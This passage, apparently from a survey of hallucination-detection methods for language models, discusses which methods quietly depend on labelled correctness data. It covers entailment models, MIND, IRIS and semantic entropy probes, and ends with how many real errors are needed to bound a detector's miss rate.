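| Model trained on human feedback | Stated confidence, IRIS | Which answers people prefer, and sometimes which are correct |
| Layer, threshold and other settings | HaloScope, semantic entropy probes | Which test answers are right |
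| Direction of the score | CCS, *OpenHalDet*'s version of HaloScope | Which end of the scale means "false" |

An entailment model is trained on pairs of texts labelled for whether one follows from the other. These labels don't mark factual errors, since both texts may be about invented events. Some consistency methods work without such a model. Measuring word overlap is often enough for short answers, but in Li, Magesh and Veeravalli's tests it did much worse when a language model decided which answers were right than when another word-overlap measure did.

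Not every method needs a model trained on human feedback, either. MIND did as well on four base models, which have had no chat training, as on two chat models. It is less clear whether IRIS needs such training, because Srey and colleagues tested it only on models trained to follow instructions. Some of those models' ability to check a statement may come from people who corrected false answers during training.

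The choice of settings matters more. Kossen and colleagues compared their probes on layers that had performed well, and identifying those layers requires correctness labels. A developer can avoid this step by copying published settings or always reading a middle layer, with some loss of accuracy. But those defaults come from other people's labelled tests, as does the evidence that high semantic entropy usually means a wrong answer. Without such tests, a developer would have only a plausible argument for using semantic entropy.

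A developer can therefore build a detector and limit its false alarms without labelled errors, but needs them to measure how many errors it misses. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than 5% of errors, a developer needs at least 59 randomly chosen errors, and the detector must catch all 59 (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). If the model is wrong 4% of the time, finding that many errors means checking about 1,500 answers. Manufactured errors are easier to obtain, but they can replace real ones in this test only if the detector catches both kinds equally often, and checking this also requires real labelled errors.
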